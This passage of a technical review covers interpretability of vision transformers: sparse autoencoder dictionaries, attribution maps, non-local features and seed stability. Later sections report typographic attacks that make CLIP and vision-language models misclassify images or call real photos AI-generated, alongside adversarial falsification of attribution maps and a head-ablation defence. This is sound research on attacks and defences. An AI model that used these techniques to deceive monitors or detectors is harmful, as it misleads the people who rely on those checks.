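Two toy features show how these methods differ. Let $e$ and $m$ be the visibility of an ear and a muzzle, from 0 (blank) to 1 (fully visible). The first feature needs both and has the strength $e \times m$. The second needs only one of them and has the strength $\min(1, e+m)$. Both features have strength 1 when the ear and the muzzle are visible. The scores for the ear, which are the same as those for the muzzle, are:

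| | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop when only the ear is hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Strength when only the ear is shown | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they give identical results for two features that work in opposite ways. Hiding one patch distinguishes the two features. The plain gradient also distinguishes them here, but only because the toy functions are so simple. In a real network, a gradient can be large for a change too small to matter.

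Gu and colleagues found direct evidence of this limit in DINOv3. They tried to strengthen class-token features by moving the patch tokens along the gradient, then turned the edited tokens back into an image and measured the features again. The response deteriorated once the change exceeded about 1% of the combined length of the patch vectors. Moving the tokens along a few dozen dictionary directions, selected and weighted using the same gradient, worked over a much wider range.

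### Disagreement between attribution and removal

AttnLRP can assign different relevance to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance in half at each multiplication, so the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In both networks, setting any one input to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

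You et al. also compared attribution scores with the effect of removing each word from a text that the language model BERT classified. On short film reviews, the scores from AttnLRP had a correlation of only 0.22 with the effects of removal, and those from integrated gradients had −0.05. A simpler form of relevance propagation, which sends relevance only through the value vectors, reached 0.52. On longer reviews, the two forms of relevance propagation were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, and integrated gradients had a correlation of zero.

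However, AttnLRP did very well when You and colleagues removed words one after another in order of relevance. On the short reviews, it separated important from unimportant words slightly better than the single-removal scores did (0.83 against 0.78). A method can therefore rank words well without accurately predicting the effect of removing a single word. These experiments used BERT and small digit classifiers, so the numbers may differ in vision transformers, but the two kinds of test would still measure different things.

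### Inserting patches into a blank image

Han and colleagues tested their maps on CLIP ViT-L/14, which uses 14-pixel patches. They trained a separate dictionary for each layer, each on 500 million patches from ImageNet. To test a map, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original photograph, highest-scoring first, while measuring how quickly the feature recovered its strength. They summarized the result as a single number, the area under the recovery curve.

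Suppose a feature needs exactly two patches out of 256. If the map ranks them first and second, the feature returns after two insertions and the area is about 0.99. If it ranks one of them first and the other 129th, the feature stays off for half the test and the area is about 0.5.

All the attribution methods were compared with a simple baseline that inserted patches in order of the feature's own activation. AttnLRP maps recovered the features much faster than this baseline, and did somewhat better even for features that fire where their evidence is. AttnLRP also did better than the three other attribution methods, though *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* describes integrated gradients as close behind. Integrated gradients did best in another of the study's tests, which traced concepts between the layers of a convolutional network. The best method may therefore depend on the network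 and the question.

The baseline was weak. A feature that fires on six patches has an activation of zero on the other 250, so its activation map gives no order for inserting them. If the feature depends on any of those 250 patches, the baseline can find them only by luck. A stronger baseline would insert the active patches first, then the patches nearest to them. If an attribution map beat that baseline, it would show that the map adds something to the simple guess that nearby context matters.

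### How common are non-local features?

Han and colleagues call a feature non-local if its most active patches lie away from its effective receptive field. They reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted the non-local ones. Before layer 9, non-local features were rare, and all of them fired only on the class token. The share rose sharply in the later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24.

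Apart from class-token features, the reviewers found no early-layer feature that fired away from its evidence, even though attention can reach across the whole image from the first layer. A class-token feature has no patch of its own, so its evidence has to be elsewhere.

The 14% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 22%, even if the reviewers judged every feature correctly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The judgements also relied on the attribution maps, so an error in a map could make a local feature look non-local. The sample was the first 100 features, which may not be typical. Han and colleagues describe their dictionaries as Matryoshka autoencoders, which usually put the most general features first. If theirs do, the share could differ in the rest of the dictionary.

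Ro and colleagues found a similar share of high shift scores (15%) in a CLIP model of the same size. That share measures a different property, because a feature can stay in place while its evidence is far away.

Examples from the late layers show why the most active patch can be misleading. One feature in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary places in its top images. Its effective receptive fields cover three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* labels it "three". Unless the number is written in the picture, no single patch contains it, so a feature for a count has to collect its evidence from several places. The label rests on a few top images, and pictures of two and four similar objects would test it better.

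The "Despair" feature may combine evidence differently. Han and colleagues report that it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. The effective receptive field can highlight both, but as the toy features show, this does not establish that the feature needs both. Measuring the feature's activation on four versions of the picture, with both, only the pills, only the face, and neither, would test whether it does.

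### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 that, unlike most features, fire outside the object they depend on. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, such a feature was among the three that contributed most to a linear classifier's score for the class.

In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, the feature would fire on the grass but not on the rabbit, yet it disappears from the grass when someone removes the rabbit. A researcher looking at a heat map of the feature could reasonably label it "grass" and, seeing that it contributes strongly to the score for "rabbit", wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their background. That would be a serious flaw, because the classifier would fail on a rabbit indoors.

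Fel and colleagues established this dependence by averaging over 8,000 randomly masked versions of the image for each explanation. The animal was the most important region every time. This is stronger evidence than an attribution map because the researchers measured how the feature responded to changes in the image.

They suggest that the network benefits from spreading evidence this way. Their classifier uses the average of the patch tokens together with the class token, so information about the rabbit in the background tokens could help it classify the image when something partly covers the animal. They did not test this explanation, and the spread could serve another purpose, such as marking the object's outline.

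Gu and colleagues found a similar feature in DINOv3. They wanted to know which patch features support a given class-token feature, and scored each patch feature $k$ by

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big|\, z_{p,k}\; g_p^{\mathsf T} w_k \,\big| ,$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is its strength on patch $p$, $w_k$ its direction in the dictionary and $g_p$ the gradient of the class-token feature at that patch. A patch feature scores high if it is active and if the class-token feature is sensitive to it. In one example from a set of bird photographs, an "Elsewhere" feature had the highest score of all. The class token can therefore be sensitive to background patches because of the information they carry about the bird.

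If an attacker covered the rabbit on the lawn with a sticker, an "Elsewhere" feature might switch off on 200 patches of grass where no pixel had changed. A monitor that compared activation maps would then locate the change in the grass.

### Is the evidence causal?

Han and colleagues named their method Causal Feature Explanation. The 2026 study keeps the acronym but changes the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, and states that it does not claim formal causal identification. The new name is more accurate because an attribution method uses the network's internal values and gradients to estimate how much each patch contributed, without changing the patch to test the effect.

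The insertion test changes the image. If a few pill patches on a blank canvas reactivate the "Despair" feature, they are sufficient to make it fire in that setting, but they may not be necessary in the original photograph, where a frowning face or an empty bottle might keep it active without them. The 2026 study describes the test as a proxy for sufficiency. A few patches on a blank canvas also make a very unnatural picture, and a feature may respond differently to it than to a photograph.

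A masking test checks whether the feature needs the pills by hiding them and leaving everything else in place. If the feature's activation drops sharply, it needed them in this picture. If the activation doesn't change, either the pills were irrelevant or something else can take their place, as with the toy feature that needs only an ear or a muzzle. Hiding the suspected substitutes along with the pills can separate these cases. Hiding an equally large region with low relevance is a useful control, because covering any part of an image may disturb the network.

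Blanking out pixels can itself distort the result, a problem called missingness bias. For vision transformers, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes dropping the tokens of the hidden patches instead. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the network still receives their locations. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which vision transformers classified images correctly after tokens were dropped, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified the same images with those regions masked. Dropping tokens would also make the insertion test less artificial, although a network that was always given 256 patches in training may still behave oddly with ten.

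Replacing an object keeps the picture closer to a normal photograph than masking it does. A researcher could swap the pills for buttons of the same size and colour. If the feature still fired, it probably responds to small scattered objects rather than to pills specifically. Masking could not show this, because it removes the pills' shape, colour and meaning all at once. The edit has to be clean, or the feature may react to traces of the edit.

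Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken a patch feature instead of editing the image, then decode the edited tokens into a picture to see what changed. One feature fired on birds with pale tails, but its top images didn't show whether it represented the colour, the pose or flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white. They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, examples of images with high and low activations and asked it which of two new images would activate a feature more. Adding the edited pictures improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly.

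These edits give evidence about what a feature represents, but they do not identify the pixels that originally activated it. They are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues ran the decoded images through the network again, single patch features had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Class-token features, which they controlled through groups of patch features, had done so 87.0% of the time.

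Attackers may be able to falsify attribution maps as well. In an experiment on the convolutional network VGG16, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* altered images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per colour channel, aiming to make each image's attribution map resemble that of a different image while keeping the network's output nearly the same. Maps from several common methods, including integrated gradients, lost evidence for the correct class. The experiment did not include AttnLRP or a vision transformer, but it suggests that a monitor should check an important map by masking the highlighted patches and measuring whether the feature changes.

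## How much depends on the layer, the model and the dictionary?

A feature may look local because of the model and layer a researcher chose, or because of how they trained the dictionary. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared the effects of the model and the dictionary by training 60 sparse autoencoders on ImageNet activations from five base-size vision transformers and scoring them on seven metrics. On most metrics, the choice of transformer mattered more than the dictionary's settings.

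### Sixty dictionaries on five backbones

The backbone explained over 90% of the variance on three metrics and over 60% on five of the seven. The dictionary settings dominated only reconstruction error. In its simplest form, such a share is

$$\text{backbone share}=\frac{\text{variance of the backbone averages}}{\text{total variance of the scores}} .$$

One unusual backbone can make the choice of backbone explain a high share of the variance. Suppose four backbones average 0.5 on some metric, the fifth averages 0, and the scores within each backbone have a standard deviation of 0.05. The choice of backbone then explains 94% of the variance, even though four of the five have the same average. The share also depends on how widely the researchers varied the settings.

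Gohil and colleagues introduced a spatial coherence metric, which tests whether features have spatial structure. Features were strongly structured on four backbones, but on Masked Autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, they had no structure beyond chance in any configuration.

Moran's I, a standard statistic for maps, shows what such a metric can detect. For a feature with strength $a_i$ on patch $i$ and average strength $\bar a$,

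$$I=\frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(a_i-\bar a)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $w_{ij}$ is 1 for patches that share an edge and 0 otherwise. On a 16 by 16 grid, an ear feature that fires equally on a block of two by three patches scores 0.61. Six active patches with no neighbours among them score about −0.03, and a random arrangement averages −0.004. A feature that fires on a single patch also scores about −0.004, although it could hardly cover less of the image. If the spatial coherence metric behaves in the same way, the Masked Autoencoder result could mean that the features are scattered or that they each cover one patch.

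Structure above chance doesn't show that the dictionary has learned anything, either. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a version of Moran's I to dictionaries for two sets of satellite data, AlphaEarth and Tessera. On both sets, the median feature scored 0.22 in a trained dictionary and 0.21 in one whose directions were frozen during training. The original vectors scored 0.65 and 0.47, so the smoothness of the dictionaries' maps probably came from the input.

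Backbones differ in this way before anyone trains a dictionary. *RADIO1D* (2026) compared the patch vectors of two newer models and found clean, coherent regions in DINOv3 but noisier, more fragmented ones in SigLIP 2. In SigLIP 2, three patches also stood out at the same positions in every image and appeared to hold information about the whole image. A feature that fired equally on those three patches and nowhere else would have a footprint entropy of only 1.6 bits, even though it represented something about the whole image.

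### What the dictionary does to the map

A standard sparse autoencoder rebuilds each token separately, so its training doesn't reward neighbouring patches for sharing a feature. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) tested an alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, on DINOv2. The paper measured the spatial frequency of feature maps, which is low when a map changes slowly across the grid and high when it changes from patch to patch. Standard dictionaries had mostly high-frequency features. SPATIAL-SAE had separate groups of low- and high-frequency features, and the frequencies of its maps were closer to those of the actual concept regions in the images.

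Both tools used the same network, layer activations and photographs, so the shortage of broad features in the standard dictionaries came at least partly from the dictionaries themselves. But the standard dictionaries rebuilt the tokens better. Their advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 at low frequencies to 0.37 at high ones, so some of the fine detail in their maps probably reflects real detail in the network. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, describe a similar problem in vision-language models, where ordinary dictionaries often split one concept into disconnected regions. Their remedy also groups patches during training.

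The dictionary's settings fix the size of the average feature's footprint exactly. If an image has $T$ tokens, and $L_0$ of the dictionary's $n$ features are active on the average token, then

$$\text{average number of tokens per feature in one image}=\frac{T\,L_0}{n} .$$

Fel and colleagues activated eight of 32,000 features on each of DINOv2's 261 tokens, so the average feature fired on 0.065 tokens per image, or about one token in every 15 images. Li trained L1-type dictionaries of 6,144 features on layer 6 of the base-size DINOv2, and 552 were active on the average token. The average feature therefore fired on 23 of the 257 tokens per image. The layers differ too, but each average depends only on the number of tokens, the dictionary size and the number of features active per token.

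A top-k rule can also shrink an individual feature's map. Suppose the ear feature ranks among the eight strongest on six patches, and between ninth and thirtieth on another fourteen. Its map covers six patches with eight active features per token and twenty patches with thirty, even if the feature's direction and the photograph stay the same.

Dictionary size can also affect what a feature represents. A larger dictionary may have separate features for left and right ears, each with a smaller map than a general ear feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that sparsity and dictionary width had the most influence on monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to one thing. This is compatible with the backbone comparison, because these settings can matter a lot within one type of model even when the differences between models are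 larger.

### From corners to foreheads

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* followed features through the layers of three base-size networks: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. The researchers described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a separate blind test, they and sixteen people from outside the field rated 640 randomly chosen features and individual neurons per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer, and found features in the early and late layers clearer than those in the middle.

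Early features responded to patterns within single patches. One feature in the first layer of the label-trained network detected L-shaped corners, but only when the patch grid didn't cut them in two. A feature in layer 5 fired on the foreheads of many kinds of animal, which requires more context than a patch of fur provides. This fits the increase in non-local features that Han and colleagues saw in CLIP's later layers.

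In a photograph of a street sign, the network's first-layer feature responds to the lettering as stripes. Features in the next two layers respond to diagonal lines and then curves, and from layer 3 onward some features respond to letters and numerals. Later features combine this information with the shape of the board. A monitor meant to detect written words would therefore find little but stripes and curves if it read only the earliest layers.

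The study also tested curve features on synthetic images in which every patch contained a curve of a chosen angle and curvature. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. Unlike the gratings of Mohan and colleagues, these images tested whether a feature responded to part of an arc. Tracing one curve feature backwards showed colour contrasts combining into lines, and lines into curves, much as they do in convolutional networks.

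To find features for position, the researchers measured how much a feature's firing depends on where the patch is. Let $f_p$ be the fraction of images in which the feature fires at position $p$, and $\bar f$ its average over all $T$ patch positions. The score is the mutual information

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{\bar f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-\bar f}\right].$$

A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. One that always fires on the leftmost column of a 14 by 14 grid, and nowhere else, scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* counted features above 0.05 as position features. This cutoff would miss a perfect detector for a single patch, which scores only 0.03, but the paper reports similar results for a range of cutoffs.

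Position features mark particular rows, columns or small areas in early layers, and their maps are more diffuse in later layers. They also help to build features that depend on an object's position. In the label-trained network, for example, a layer 3 feature for the left side of an object draws on sharper position features from layers 0 and 1. A test for positional locality would classify the layer 3 feature differently from the early features that help to produce it, because they are tied to fixed places on the grid, while the place where it fires can move with the object.

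Comparing layers with one fixed dictionary could be misleading, because deeper layers, except the last two, generally need more features, or more features active at once, for the same reconstruction quality. The researchers therefore chose settings for each layer that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

### Features that change layers during training

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, asked when features appear and whether they stay in the same layer. They trained a very small vision transformer on ImageNet labels for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. For many checkpoints, they trained a separate dictionary of 960 features on the class tokens of each of the 12 layers.

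To follow a feature, they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated it and compared that ranking with rankings from other layers and checkpoints. They got one correlation by applying the original dictionary to the other layer and another by finding the best match in that layer's own dictionary, and used the higher one as the feature's similarity score. A feature counted as migrating if it was concentrated in a few layers and the centre of its scores moved by more than one layer.

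Most migration happened early in training and went toward earlier layers. Where movement was strongest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of the features from any layer and checkpoint migrated toward deeper layers. Deeper layers settled sooner than shallow ones. In the samples that Järve and colleagues classified, features specific to one ImageNet class rose from 70 of 825 (8%) after the first epoch to 461 of 1,406 (33%) after the last.

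The scoring method could make some features seem to persist when they don't. The best of 960 possible matches will often correlate somewhat with a feature by chance. Järve and colleagues also set each feature's threshold at half its second-highest similarity score, so a feature whose best match elsewhere scored 0.10 would count as present wherever it scored above 0.05. Repeating the comparison with the images in random order would show how often chance matches pass the threshold.

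The results cover only one kind of training, and Järve and colleagues left repeated runs to future work. The results also describe which layer a feature is in, not where it fires in the image. A class feature that moves from layer 9 to layer 7 could still draw on the whole image throughout.

### Which tokens go into the dictionary

The features a dictionary learns depend on the tokens used to train it. *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* offers eight public dictionaries, each for a different layer of a CLIP model. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens drawn from all 257 positions. Class tokens probably had as little weight in their training as in the training of Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary.

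Throughout training, these dictionaries reconstructed the outer patches more accurately than the middle ones. The post suggests that the middle patches contain more information because photographers tend to put the main object there. Consistent with this, Joseph and colleagues found more active features near the centre of CLIP's grid. But the post uses mean squared error, which is lower for a shorter vector even if the same fraction of it is missing, so the outer patches may just have shorter vectors. Dividing each patch's error by its variance would separate the two explanations. Either way, a monitor that flags tokens for high reconstruction error should compare each patch with patches at the same position in other images, or it will flag too many in the middle.

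Training on a few random patches per image gives the dictionary more varied data for the same number of tokens. With all 256 patches from each image, 256 million patch tokens cover a million images; with four patches from each, they cover 64 million. Neighbouring patches often resemble each other, so the wider sample is likely to include more rare objects. Researchers can still run the trained dictionary on every patch to produce complete activation maps. If they always include the class token with the four patches, it makes up a fifth of the training data, compared with 1/257 when they use all the patches.

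A dictionary trained only on class tokens, like those of Järve and colleagues, is not trained to represent features that never reach the class token. Training on the pooled output, the average of all the patches, favours broad features. An ear feature with strength 1 on six of 256 patches contributes only about 0.02 to the average, while a blur feature on every patch keeps its full strength. *Archetypal SAE* used pooled vectors to test whether dictionaries gave each object in a collage its own feature. Such a feature can identify an object in the collage but cannot show its position.

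### Centring and scaling

Long vectors get a lot of influence in training because the reconstruction error is squared. If three patches out of 256 are ten times longer than the rest, they account for 54% of the total squared length. Li subtracts the average token $m$ and divides by one number for the whole layer, while the residual replacement study normalises each token by its own mean and standard deviation:

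$$x'=\frac{x-m}{\alpha}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x'=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} .$$

Dividing every token by the same $\alpha$ leaves the long tokens ten times longer than the others, before centring. Normalising each token separately gives all tokens the same length and therefore similar influence. This doesn't help if one very large entry makes up nearly all of a token's length, because the token's other entries shrink to almost zero.

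High-norm tokens can also make a dictionary look more accurate than it is. For the base-size DINOv2, *Beyond Semantics* reports that the dictionary left only 3.9% of the variance unexplained across all tokens. But the average cosine similarity between a token and its reconstruction was 0.911, which corresponds to leaving about 17% of a token's squared length unexplained. The two figures probably differ because high-norm tokens supplied much of the variance, and the dictionary left only 0.1% of theirs unexplained. In the base-size DeiT III, where the dictionary reconstructed high-norm tokens less well (10.1% unexplained), the overall figure was 21.5%. Researchers interested in local features should therefore report the error for ordinary patches separately.

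### Why two runs give two dictionaries

Training starts from random numbers, and two runs with different random seeds can end with different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* measures the agreement by pairing each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, so that the average cosine similarity between their directions is as high as possible:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k\cdot d'_{\pi(k)} .$$

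Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, with length one, and $\pi$ is the pairing. Two identical dictionaries score 1. These are the results for dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

For the top-k dictionary, the paper roughly interprets a score near 0.5 to mean that half of the features recur and half are new, but an average of 0.54 could also arise if every feature changed partly. This agreement is well above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 2,000 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.12. However, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with limited computing power, the agreement between runs can still be within 1.5% of the level for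 random dictionaries when reconstruction appears to have converged.

An archetypal dictionary limits where the directions can point. The researchers first group all the training tokens into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres in a matrix $C$. Each dictionary direction must then be a weighted average of those centres, plus a small correction in the relaxed version:

$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to one, and a fixed limit keeps the correction $\Lambda$ small. These constraints keep the archetypal dictionary's directions near the data, which leaves fewer solutions that different runs can reach. An ordinary dictionary's directions can lie anywhere that lowers the error, including far from any real token.

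Some of the improvement may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the paper's sample code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so the initial directions are the cluster centres. Two runs that share the same centres would start from the same dictionary. According to Li, later work by Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal dictionaries to their initialisation and to the metric used to score stability. A fairer test would recompute the clusters for each run and start $W$ from random weights.

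Matching directions are also not enough for a claim about where a feature fires. Li compares what two matched features add to the tokens of a layer, using the error

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ that of their strengths across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two ear features have the same direction and overall strength, but one favours left ears and the other right ears, so that $\rho$ is 0.8. The error is then 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. For locality, $\rho$ is the most useful of the three because it compares the activation maps. Li demonstrated the problem by keeping every direction in a dictionary but exchanging the encoder weights that decide when each feature fires. All the directions still matched perfectly, and none of the pairs had the same effect on the network's output.

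### Checks for a claim about locality

A researcher who reports that 15% of features are global should train several dictionaries with different seeds and give the range. For a claim about one feature, the researcher should check that its match in another dictionary activates on the same parts of the same images. Work on language models suggests that seeds can matter more than deliberate changes to the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants with three seeds each. On 15 of 34 scores, the choice of variant accounted for less than a tenth of the variance, and the rest came from differences between seeds and between snapshots of the same run.

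A second backbone should have been trained differently from the first, because two versions of CLIP may share the same peculiarities. The number of active features per token and the dictionary size should stay the same, or the average footprint will change for reasons unrelated to the network. Gohil and colleagues found that reconstruction error and the preservation of downstream performance diverged across backbones, so good reconstruction on both is not sufficient.

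A shuffled-position baseline can test whether a map has spatial structure. A researcher moves the map's 256 values to random patches, recomputes the score and repeats this a thousand times. A map with spatial structure should score higher than nearly all its shuffled versions. But with 32,000 features, a 1% cutoff would pass about 320 by chance, so the cutoff has to be stricter. Features that fire on only one patch need a different test, because their shuffled maps also have a single active patch.

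Shuffling patches tests only whether a map is smooth, so a feature that always fires on the left side would pass. Exchanging whole maps between photographs tests whether the map depends on the image. An ear feature's map should overlap with the ears in its own photograph much more than with those in another, while a left-side feature's map should fit both equally well. *Sparse Groundings* uses a related control for claims about what patches represent. It keeps the coordinates of the selected patches but removes the image content, so any remaining success must come from position. Across six vision encoders and two dictionaries, this control and another that replaced the object with background changed the conclusions in three places.

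## How does written text in an image take over the class token?

In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that writing the name of a class on an image could make CLIP predict that class. CLIP classifies an image from its class token, so the word can change the prediction only if attention carries information about it to that token from the few patches it covers. Researchers have since found the attention heads that carry much of this information and switched them off, which makes CLIP harder to fool but worse at reading text.

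### Are newer models still vulnerable?

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word sat next to an object. They also made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, for example between "clock" and "taxi". Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Some of the results, in percent, were:

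| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

With the word visible, OpenAI's original CLIP models did worse than random guessing. The LLaVA models, which can answer questions about images, use CLIP-L/14-336px as their image network, yet the largest of them was right 85% of the time. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes such a system less vulnerable, but Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did worse than the version with 4 billion (52.0% against 58.1%). Training data also matters, since base-size CLIP models with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% depending on which images they had learned from.

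A sticky note with an unrelated word is a weak attack, though. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of the SCAM questions correctly, but only 55% on a harder benchmark, for which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, got 4.5% right on the harder benchmark.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the appearance or the meaning of the added text lowers accuracy. They edited only that text in 600 attacked images and asked two open models the same questions. Blurring the text slightly, lowering its contrast, rotating it, shrinking it or changing its font raised average accuracy from 57% to 65%. Deleting it, or replacing it with meaningless characters or a neutral word such as "object", raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% on clean images. The models were therefore responding mostly to the text's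 meaning.

Later commercial models can also follow misleading text. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked several models whether images were real or AI-generated. When they printed a file path containing the label "fake" on real photographs, GPT-5.4 reversed 80% of its correct verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 97%. Printing two random words instead reversed only 7% and 9%. In models that could answer with or without written reasoning, the attacks were more successful with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons.

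Larger models were often easier to fool in this task. The label "fake" reversed 57% of correct verdicts in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 89% in the 27-billion version, whereas larger LLaVA models had resisted the sticky notes better. The difference may depend on how much the picture reveals. A clock is easy to recognise, but GPT-5.4 identified only 49% of the AI-generated images even without an attack, so it had little visual evidence to weigh against a written claim. A file path is also arguably evidence of where a picture came from, so trusting it is a more understandable mistake than calling a clock a taxi.

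Other systems still use CLIP as a component. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), for instance, studies printed stickers as attacks on household robots that rely on it. Research on how text takes over an image's representation has also mostly used CLIP, because its weights are public and its answer depends on a single token.

### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, studied how OpenCLIP models of five sizes process written words in images. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word.

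The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half and ended above 99% in all five models. The final class token therefore almost always contains enough information to identify which of the 100 names is printed on the picture.

The word may be present in the patches long before that. In the label-trained network described earlier, some patch features responded to letters from layer 3 onward, though CLIP may differ. If CLIP's patches do carry the word early, the late rise in the word probe's accuracy would mark where the class token starts collecting information about the lettering. This rise roughly coincides with the increase in active features that Joseph and colleagues counted on the class token of another base-size CLIP.

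Hufe and colleagues then compared the probes' accuracy before and after each step within a layer. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, while the MLP tended to lower it. Information about the word can reach the class token only through attention, because the MLP cannot move anything between tokens. They suggest that the MLP compresses or discards information. In the base-size model, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the class token's variation mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLP, although the last few layers did not follow this pattern.

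### Finding the heads that look at text

Each layer of the base-size model has 12 attention heads. To find the ones that focus on lettering, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little text. They then measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the bottom two rows. Averaged over the images, their typographic attention score is

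$$T=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t\in\text{patches}}A_t(x)},$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of images and $A_t(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$. Attention that the class token gives to itself does not count. On a 14 by 14 grid, a head that attended equally to all patches would score 2/14, or 0.14.

In the base-size model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers containing these heads.

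A head that always attended to the bottom of the picture would also score well, because the text was always there, so a high score doesn't prove that a head responds to text. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to rank the heads. They then went down the ranking, cancelling one head at a time, and left each head cancelled if this improved accuracy on the attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

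Cancelling a head here means setting what it adds to the class token to zero. The head continues to update the patch tokens as before. This is the whole defence, which the researchers call Dyslexify, and it requires no retraining. These are its results on ImageNet-100, in percent:

| OpenCLIP size | Heads cancelled | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, text blurred | Change on clean images, Dyslexify |
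|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| Large | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 |
| Huge | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| Giant | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 |

The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, and the loss on clean images stayed below one point. On two other sets of clean images, the Large model lost 1.2 and 1.7 points. The researchers calculated that the defence cancelled at most 10.1% of a model's heads. That figure is for the Large model and assumes 12 heads per layer. The standard Large network has 16, which would make it 7.6%.

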